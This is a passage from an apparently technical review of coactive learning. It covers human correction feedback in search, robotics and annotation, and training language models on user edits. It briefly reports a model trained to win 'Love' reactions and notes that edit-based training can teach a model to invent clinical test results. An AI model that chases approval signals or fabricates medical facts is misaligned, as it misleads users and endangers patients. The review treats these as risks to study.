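The alternatives also lose information, because they count how often an option wins but ignore how much better it is. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, they could therefore prefer two trivial improvements to correcting a dangerous medical error. A group whose majority preferences form a cycle can still have a well-defined average utility, although votes alone may not reveal it.

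The strongest evidence against relying on a utility comes from the two goods. The family-only utility fits every separate answer and leaves no slack, yet the resulting rule has a regret of 0.85. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a utility captures what the person cares about. Flanigan and Si's simulations also suggest that a fitted utility is safer for many small decisions than for a few important ones. For the important ones, it is worth asking people for their reasons or showing them the related decisions together.

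Using one utility for a whole group can also suppress minority preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues show that a language model fully optimised for a single score tends to give only one response to each prompt. A model trained to reach a von Neumann winner mixes several responses when no response beats all the others, but if one response beats every alternative, even with just 51% of the votes, the model gives that response every time.

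## Do real people supply the improvements the theory assumes?

The bounds are useful only if people's answers are better than the proposals, at least on average. The most direct test comes from web search. Studies of people correcting robots add some evidence, and other research measures how consistently people judge AI outputs.

### Clicks in web search

Shivaswamy and Joachims used recordings from an earlier experiment in which 16 undergraduates answered the same ten questions with Google. Five questions called for information and five for a particular website. Students often rephrased their queries, so the researchers grouped each student's searches on one question into a chain. The chains averaged 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks.

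To infer the returned ranking, the researchers took the first query's results and put every page the student clicked anywhere in the chain at the top, so the new ranking could include pages the first query hadn't found. Five other students then ranked the pages from each chain by relevance, and the researchers converted these rankings into scores from 0 to 5. The utility of a ranking was the sum of the scores of its top ten pages, with lower positions counting for less.

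The inferred ranking was better than Google's in about 60% of queries, worse in about 10% and equally good in about 30%. In 88% of the ties, the ranking hadn't changed because the student had clicked only the top page or nothing. Among the rankings that did change, about 82% were better and 14% worse.

The experiment also tested whether clicks stay reliable when the proposal is poor. About a third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw the top two swapped. Their clicks still mostly improved the rankings. However, the reversed list is an easy test. If Google's order was right, moving any lower page to the top puts it above worse pages, so even random clicks would look like improvements. The students' clicks also mostly improved the unaltered results, which are a harder test because a random click would usually make a good ranking worse.

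Sixteen students with ten questions each could produce at most 160 chains. These chains aren't independent, because each student contributed several and all the students had the same questions. The researchers used assessors' judgements to measure utility, and these may differ from what the searching student wanted.

A more important limit is that the percentages give only the sign of the gain, whereas α depends on its size relative to the gap. Suppose 60% of answers are better and 10% are worse, and that a better answer closes half the gap while a worse one loses as much as the whole gap. The expected gain is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2 times the gap, so α is 0.2. With the same percentages, if a better answer closes only a sixth of the gap, the expected gain is zero and the learner has no guarantee of improving. The assessors' scores would have allowed an estimate of the gap, at least among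 the pages they judged, but Shivaswamy and Joachims report only the gains. However, the live search experiment with perturbed rankings suggests that real clicks are good enough to learn from.

### Correcting a robot's movements

Jain and colleagues trained Baxter, an assembly-line robot, to check out groceries and PR2, a household robot, to do chores. Users watched each planned movement in a simulator, then either chose a better path from a ranked list or moved a single point of the path. They moved the point by hand on Baxter and on a screen for PR2. Moving a point helps when every path on the list is bad.

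The learning algorithm, the trajectory preference perceptron, applies the preference perceptron to a sample of possible paths. One set of its weights covers pairs of object properties, such as a liquid near something electronic, and how close the objects get. The other covers 75 features of the movement, including the arm's posture, the tilt of the carried object and its distance from nearby surfaces.

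The researchers first tested the algorithm on 3,400 paths that experts had rated from 1 to 5. They divided the proposed path's rating by the best available path's rating and averaged the result over 20 corrections.

| Method | Groceries | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each correction as the ideal path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
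| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third method performed poorly because it accumulated contradictory examples, according to Jain and colleagues.

In the user study, five undergraduates trained the Baxter robot and two trained the PR2 robot. Each student received ten tasks and gave corrections until they were satisfied with the proposed path. Baxter's users averaged about three choices from the list and two corrections by hand per task, which took 5.5 minutes. They made more corrections by hand on harder tasks. After about five corrections, the learned paths were better than those of a model trained on the experts' ratings.

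Baxter's users stopped before the paths were ideal. They rated their own final paths 3.8 out of 5 on average, and two of the five rated other users' paths higher than their own. People may therefore accept a proposal that falls short of their ideal, although the planner may not always have had a better path to offer. The study also didn't compare each correction with the path it replaced, so it doesn't show whether each correction was an improvement or provide a value for α.

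### When people intervene

People's willingness to correct a robot depends on how well it has been doing. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person saw 64 attempts. The robot's plan would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the others. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans.

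People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot (p < 0.0001) and were more likely to give the good robot unnecessary ones (p = 0.017), the opposite of what the researchers expected. This suggests that α isn't a fixed trait of a person and could change as the learner improves. A poor learner might get too few corrections to improve quickly. Unnecessary corrections do little harm if the person guides the shape to the same hole, but they could keep a good learner from settling if they make the movement worse.

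People who used more physical effort also made more precise corrections, so a quick nudge may well bring a smaller gain than a careful correction.

A correction can also change something the person did not mean to change. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) simulates a person who wants a robot to carry a cup closer to the table but accidentally pulls it towards their own body as well. A learner that updated all features at once wrongly inferred that the person wanted the cup nearer to them, and the person had to correct it during 5.24 time steps on average. A learner that updated one feature per correction needed correcting during only 3.56. The preference perceptron also updates all features at once, so it has the same weakness.

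The timing of a correction also carries information, which the perceptron doesn't use. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing helped a robot infer a person's goal from the start of a correction, but did little to make its estimate more precise at the end.

### Agreement about AI outputs

In most research on human feedback to language models, people judge outputs rather than improve them. This research therefore gives only indirect evidence about corrections, but it shows how much people's judgements vary.

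de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people per pair. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.25 (unrelated to the α of coactive learning), and the choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more about law than about the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on a sample of 300 pairs.

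Disagreement between people can reflect either mistakes or different tastes. If the 16 experts all had the same taste and made independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 71.4% would mean that each was wrong about 17% of the time. The report study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these judgements. But if the experts did share a taste, a model that learned it perfectly would agree with an individual expert 83% of the time, because only the expert would make mistakes. If the experts have different tastes, more data won't produce a single model that suits them all.

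Asking the same person twice separates mistakes from differences between people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Both answers in each pair drew on the participants' own past queries, and one also drew on stored personal memories.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
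|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People changed their own judgements here about as often as the experts disagreed with one another, although the tasks differed. With only 75 judgements, the margin of error for the overall rate is about 11 percentage points even if all of them were independent, and the difference in rates between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change.

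The same person's scores also vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two existing datasets in which some people scored nearly identical material more than once. In a dataset of chatbot conversation ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. Their scores for two requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. These cases come from only three pairs of requests, so the rate may not apply more widely.

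Some of these errors were systematic. People who were more inconsistent than the median rated the requests 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Part of this difference could be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent people really are more lenient, averaging over more of them won't remove the bias.

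### Order, length and fatigue

Order mattered little in the two studies that tested it, unlike in web search. De Langis and colleagues randomized the order of the answers and found no preference for the first or second. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who saw pairs again in reverse order also gave stable judgments, though of how similar the two responses were rather than which was better.

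Length is more of a concern. De Langis and colleagues blurred the texts in their study until the reader moved the mouse over them, which showed what each person had read. People often skipped the ends of answers. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose. Skipping wasn't associated with more disagreement, but two people who both miss a mistake in the last paragraph can still agree. The study also left out the longest tenth of the texts, so it can't show what happens with very long ones.

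The clearest measurement of decline over time comes from people labelling tweets rather than AI outputs. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. There were five possible labels, so two students agreed about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign of inattention.

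The students disagreed hardly more on longer tweets, and working faster had no clear effect. Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The near-perfect agreement could mean that the students sometimes worked together. The later batches also coincided with exams and deadlines, so the labelling work may not be the only cause of the decline.

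Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress or distressing material could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. The hypothesis is untested, and it is hard to check because preference datasets rarely record how long raters had worked or what they had seen before.

### Noise, constant harm or drift?

Errors matter most if they persist once the proposals are good, as in the earlier examples of slack. Missed corrections may only slow learning, or they may keep regret from reaching zero. If someone overlooks half of the necessary corrections at random, α halves and the learner needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee, but regret still tends to zero. If they accept every proposal within 0.2 of the best, regret can stay at 0.2 forever. The robot users who stopped at 3.8 out of 5 may have been accepting proposals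 that were close enough to the best.

| Error | Likely effect on the learner |
|---|---|
| Overlooking corrections at random | harmless noise, but slower learning |
| Wavering between options of similar value | nearly harmless, because each mistake costs little |
| Reversing a strong preference by mistake | constant harm for the perceptron |
| Accepting anything good enough | constant harm, up to the person's tolerance |
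| Side effects of a correction | constant harm, unless the person notices and undoes them |
| Not reading to the end | constant harm, because the same part always goes unchecked |
| Stress shared by many raters | constant harm while it lasts, if the hypothesis is right |
| Fatigue | harm that grows over time and can look like drift |
| Noticing more on a second look | drift in judgement, not in taste |

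Reversals of strong preferences matter more than reversals of slight ones. In the memory study, people failed to repeat 26% of their strong preferences. If every failure was a reversal and the errors were independent, each answer had about a 15% chance of being wrong. In the earlier example where the perceptron alternates between options a and b, an error rate of 15% instead of 10% would raise the regret floor from 0.038 to 0.057. People may be more reliable when they make corrections, since they probably correct only what they feel strongly about.

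The last row of the table is based on a single rater, who re-scored some AI-generated images for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) after six months. Agreement with the first scores was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54), and most changes were by one level. In several cases the rater lowered a score after noticing a mistake, such as missing or incorrect signs that a dog was a guide dog. A learner should follow these corrections because the later scores are more accurate, even though the rater's taste may have stayed the same.

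None of these studies measured α, slack or path length. To estimate α and slack, researchers need the values of the proposal, the correction and the best option on the same scale. The click study came close to providing these values, and robot studies could obtain them by having users rate all three paths. These ratings would contain errors too, but researchers could average several ratings to reduce the error.

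Path length is harder to measure because errors in the estimates add to it. Suppose a person's true weights have length 1 and never change, and researchers estimate them in 50 separate sessions with an independent error of length 0.1 each time. Two consecutive estimates will typically be about 0.14 apart, which gives a total path length of about 7. Four complete reversals of taste would give 8. Repeating some sessions on the same day would show how much of the apparent movement is noise.

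## Does the theory carry over to language models that learn from user edits?

When a person edits a draft before sending it, they prefer the edited text to the draft, so the edit is improvement feedback. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, therefore proposed coactive learning as a way to train language models. An edited text is usually too imperfect to use as an example of an ideal answer, but coactive learning only needs it to be better than the draft. Their training algorithm, CoRLL, was effective in experiments even with weak and noisy feedback.

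### Sampling, non-linearity and a visible cost

The preference perceptron's proof assumes that the learner proposes the highest-scoring option and that the score is linear in the weights. Neither assumption holds for a language model, which samples text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns it a probability that is a non-linear function of billions of parameters. Developers can also measure how much of each draft the person changed, whereas a coactive learner never observes its loss.

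Sampling weakens the guarantee without destroying it. Suppose the score is still linear, but the learner samples among N options, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the score. Its proposal then scores at most ln N below the top option on average. In the perceptron's proof, the middle term in the growth of the squared length was never positive. It can now reach 2 ln N on average, and the rest of the proof goes through:

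expected average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σₜ ξ̄ₜ + ‖w⋆‖ √(4R² + 2 ln N) / (α√T)

This bound follows from Shivaswamy and Joachims's proof but isn't in their papers. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln N is about 1,082. With R = 1, the second term is 23 times as large as the perceptron's, so reaching the same guarantee takes about 540 times as many edits.

Non-linearity is a bigger problem. A better answer always moves a linear model in a useful direction, but the direction of an update in a neural network depends on the current parameters, and a better edit isn't guaranteed to move them closer to good ones. A developer could restore linearity by freezing the network and learning only a set of weights on its internal features, but the model could then express fewer preferences.

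The observed penalty is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the edited text. It measures the person's effort, which can differ greatly from the utility lost. Correcting a dangerous dose may take one word, while changing prose to bullet points may affect every line. If someone sends every draft unread, the penalty is zero, however poor the drafts are.

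### Preferences written in words

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) avoided non-linear training by leaving the model unchanged. When an edit is large enough, their algorithm, CIPHER, prompts the model to describe a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points", and stores the description with the context. For a new document, CIPHER looks up the preferences from the most similar past contexts, combines them and adds the result to the prompt.

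GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, for example a question-and-answer style for film reviews. Each test ran for 200 documents. The table gives the average edit distance per document, in tokens, and uses the best version of CIPHER for each task.

| Assistant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
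| CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| Told the true preference | 33 | 9 |

If the last row is the benchmark, CIPHER's average regret is 132 tokens for summaries and 33 for emails, compared with 208 and 146 with no learning. A learner that inferred one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning, with 290 to 326 tokens. It had the same problem as the day-trip learner that lacked a feature for the season.

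Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit some of the summaries. Their edits totalled 211 tokens on average for CIPHER and 98 for the assistant that knew the preference. But the researchers told these people which preference to apply, so the edits don't show what people change for their own purposes.

### Three signals from one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed theory of training on edits. It assumes a log of n past interactions. In each one, a reference model wrote a response y to a context x, and the user edited it into y′ or left it unchanged (y′ = y). The developer first trains on this log, and the assistant then serves users for T more rounds, with the edit distance as its loss in each. These rounds may be too few for another full training run.

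Each logged edit can serve as training data in three ways:

- **An example to imitate.** Supervised fine-tuning makes the edited text more likely.
- **A preference pair.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Son and colleagues adapted to drift, makes the edited text more likely relative to the draft.
- **A cost.** The developer fits a model that predicts the edit distance, then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to keep it low.

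An unedited draft has a different effect under each signal. Imitation reinforces it, and the cost model records a zero. In DPO, the pair has no effect on training because its two texts are identical.

Misra and colleagues judge a model by its expected edit cost plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If c(x, y) is the expected edit distance for response y, the best model is

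π⋆(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y)/β)

where π_ref gives the reference model's probabilities. Regret adds up how far each round's expected cost, including the penalty, exceeds that of π⋆. The benchmark is therefore a random mixture of responses, unlike the single best option in coactive learning.

### The balance equation

The theory needs an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the person turns y into y′. The balance equation requires

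q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π⋆(y′ | x) / π⋆(y | x)

People must therefore change a worse response into a better one more often than the reverse, and the ratio of these two frequencies must equal the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's under the best model.

Suppose there are two possible drafts, good and poor, and changing one into the other has an edit cost of 1. The person improves a poor draft 60% of the time and spoils a good one 15% of the time, so the expected edit costs are 0.6 and 0.15. If the reference model writes each draft half the time, the balance equation holds when the best model writes the good one 80% of the time, because 0.8/0.2 = 0.6/0.15 = 4. The formula for π⋆ gives this ratio only if β is 0.325. The developer can't choose β freely, because the person's behaviour determines it.

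The balance equation justifies DPO because it produces Bradley-Terry preferences, the logistic model of choice used earlier for dueling bandits. Both drafts appear in the same pair if the person improves a poor draft, which happens in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of interactions, or spoils a good one, which happens in 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%. The good draft is therefore the edited version in 80% of these pairs. In general,

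P(y′ is the edited version) = σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β)

where σ is the logistic function. In the example, σ(0.45/0.325) is also 0.8.

However, the assumption excludes the ideal user of coactive learning, who never makes a good draft worse. For that user, the left side of the balance equation is infinite, so no positive β satisfies the equation. DPO would still push the model towards the good draft, but the theorem would no longer apply.

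The equation also links the person's behaviour to the reference model. Suppose the same person uses a better reference model, which writes the good draft 90% of the time. The best model's ratio is now at least 9, because it starts at 0.9/0.1 and the penalty for edits only raises it, but the person's ratio is still 4. No β satisfies the equation, and training on the edits can make the model worse. The person improves a poor draft in 6% of interactions and spoils a good one in 13.5%, so most pairs now favour the poor draft. With unlimited data, imitation would lower the share of good drafts from 90% to 82.5%, and fully optimised DPO would lower it to 64% with a DPO penalty of 0.5 or 0.3% with a penalty of 0.1. Only the cost signal still favours the good draft.

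This example assumes frequent mistakes. But a good model needs few corrections, so even occasional bad edits can make up a large share of the changed pairs in its edit log.

### What each signal guarantees

Misra and colleagues also assume that the person turns any draft into the single best response with probability at least γ. Together with the balance equation, this ensures that one round of edits shrinks the distance between the distribution of responses and π⋆ to at most 1 − γ times its old value. Distance here means half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

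In the example with equally likely drafts, γ is 0.6. Edits raise the share of good drafts from 50% to 72.5%, which reduces the distance to π⋆ from 0.3 to 0.075, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.12.

The three bounds on excess cost share a term that shrinks like 1/√n, but they differ in what else they require.

| Signal | Error that more data can't remove | When the bound is best |
|---|---|---|
| Example to imitate | up to order (1 − γ) × the reference model's distance from π⋆ | edits often reach the best response, or the reference model is already close |
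| Preference pair | none | the logged pairs cover the responses that trained models would give |
| Cost | none | the cost is simple to predict, and the reference model often gives good responses |

Imitation has an error that more data doesn't remove, because it copies the edited texts, including those that are only partly improved. In the example, a model trained on unlimited data would write the good draft 72.5% of the time instead of 80%. DPO avoids this error because it compares each edit with its draft. The result for costs doesn't need the balance equation, but it relies on a cautious estimate, the highest cost given by any cost function that fits the data. This estimate is impractical to compute in general.

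For whole texts, the constants in the DPO bound are enormous. The required number of edits grows exponentially with the largest change in log-probability that training may cause. If training can make a response up to 148 times more or less likely, this exponential factor is about 485 million. A 100-token response becomes that much more likely if each token becomes only about 5% more likely.

The DPO proof also has a gap. It calculates the distribution of logged pairs as if the edited text didn't depend on the draft, although most edits keep much of it. In the example, good and poor drafts appear together in 37.5% of the log, but the formula in the proof gives 50%. Measuring coverage on the actual pairs would repair the theorem. The result would then depend on how far edits depart from the drafts, which weakens the paper's claim that DPO's guarantee doesn't depend on how quickly users reach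 the best response.

### Choosing a model while users edit

Since no signal is always best, Misra and colleagues combine them in two ways. Early ensembling trains one model on a weighted sum of the imitation and DPO losses. Late ensembling trains several models and lets a bandit algorithm choose among them during use. The bandit first tries each model once. In each later round t, it picks the model with the lowest value of

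average edit cost so far − k √(ln t / N)

where N counts how often it has used the model and k is a constant. The second term favours models it has rarely tried. The bandit needs only edit distances, so it can respond quickly to a new group of users, but it can't do better in the long run than the best model on its list.

A third algorithm, in the paper's appendix, learns entirely online. It serves users with one model for an epoch, trains the next model to imitate the texts they edited, and repeats this with a longer epoch each time. The repetition removes the permanent error that comes from imitating a single log. With unlimited data in each epoch, the share of good drafts in the example would rise from 50% to 72.5%, 78.1% and 79.5%, approaching the best model's 80%.

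Like the preference perceptron's, the algorithm's total regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the bound depends heavily on γ. If regret is scaled so that no round can lose more than 2, the bound for a million rounds is 0.36 per round at γ = 0.5 and 52 at γ = 0.01. These figures leave out constants and a further logarithmic factor. An email has countless acceptable wordings, and the chance that someone turns any draft into one particular text is probably far below 1%. The perceptron's guarantee places no requirement on this chance.

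### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested their methods on versions of Gao's two tasks. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. The logs contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each of two kinds of user. A strong user applied every hidden preference in each edit, while a weak user applied only a random subset. The test lasted 200 rounds with a strong user, and the researchers repeated it three times.

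The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft. The last column is each method's largest gap to the best method in any of the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
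| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Imitation worked much better on summaries when the logged edits came from a strong user, as the theory predicts, but for emails the difference was small. DPO did better than imitation with weak users, also as predicted, but when trained on a strong user's edits to summaries, it did worse than no training. This may be partly because models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions.

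Both ensembles avoided the worst failures. The paper emphasises that late ensembling had the lowest worst-case gap, but its lead over early ensembling (0.159 against 0.161) is much smaller than the variation between runs. The results were similar when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user at test time.

These experiments test the methods more than the theory. The researchers didn't check whether their simulated users satisfied the balance equation, and they didn't run the method that learns from costs. The weak user is a useful model of partial edits, but it chooses at random among genuine preferences, so it doesn't represent someone who edits carelessly or for reasons unrelated to the draft's quality.

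### What real edits contain

Real edits can contain information that the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 consultations in which clinicians used a commercial product that drafts medical notes. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, meaning a clinical change that the model's input didn't support, such as adding a recent test result.

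This problem differs from careless editing because the clinician's note is better than the draft, so the edit has a positive gain. But a model that imitates the edit may learn to invent test results. In the earlier case of missing features, the learner could ask why an option was better. Here an explanation wouldn't help with the next patient, whose results are also missing from the input.

Edit distance can even favor a draft that invents a fact over one that omits it. Suppose a patient's potassium level is 5.9. If the draft omits it, the clinician has to insert "potassium 5.9". If the draft gives a made-up value of 4.1, the clinician only has to replace one number. The invented value therefore requires a smaller edit, although it's more dangerous than the omission if the clinician overlooks it.

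Because real clinical edits aren't public, Jeong and colleagues ran their training experiments on partly artificial ones. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians'. The Gemma model's score for matching medical terms, for example, rose from 0.229 to 0.359. But all three models' summaries also contained more unsupported claims, and the accuracy of the Qwen model's summaries fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

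The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find the ungrounded edits and undo them before training. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In 80% of cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained one in 90% of cases.

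Filtering out personal style was harder. When GPT-5.5 judged whether an edit reflected one clinician's taste or would suit clinicians generally, it agreed with the experts on only 52% of edits, and the experts were unanimous on just 64%. Whether to remove such edits depends on whom the model serves. One clinician's preference for bullet points is useful feedback for their own assistant, but it may make a shared model worse for others.

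Unedited text is ambiguous too. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant. How they handled its suggestions depended mainly on what they needed at that moment, how good the suggestions seemed and their own style. A person may therefore keep a mediocre sentence for convenience.

Other studies of real users rely on weaker signals than edits. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) extracted feedback from two large collections of chatbot conversations. Using what users had asked for, as well as whether they were satisfied, improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to attract "Love" reactions, which rose by 28% in live tests. Since the model was trained to attract these reactions, the increase doesn't show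 that its answers were more useful.

Edits could help researchers estimate α if they also scored the texts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) gives an example in which editing a passage about a rainstorm raised its writing-quality score from 3.3 to 7.0. To estimate α from this example, researchers would also need a score for the best available version.

### Which guarantees transfer?

The definitions of α-informative feedback and slack apply to edits without change, because they depend only on the values of texts, not on how the learner works. The perceptron's regret bound transfers only to a learner with fixed features and linear weights, with an added term for sampling. For a language model whose weights are all trained, the bound is only an analogy. It gives a reason to expect partial edits to be useful, but it doesn't determine how many a developer needs.

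The faster bounds are even harder to apply to language models. A full Newton matrix for a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries. With 4,000 frozen features, the matrix would be manageable, but n ln T would fall below √T only after about 8 billion edits.

The bounds of Misra and colleagues cover sampled responses and non-linear models, so they are more than an analogy for language models. Their weak point is their model of how users edit. Developers could test this model by offering people's edited texts to similar users as new drafts and counting how often those users change them back. If the balance equation holds, the ratio of the edit rates in the two directions should match the theory's prediction.
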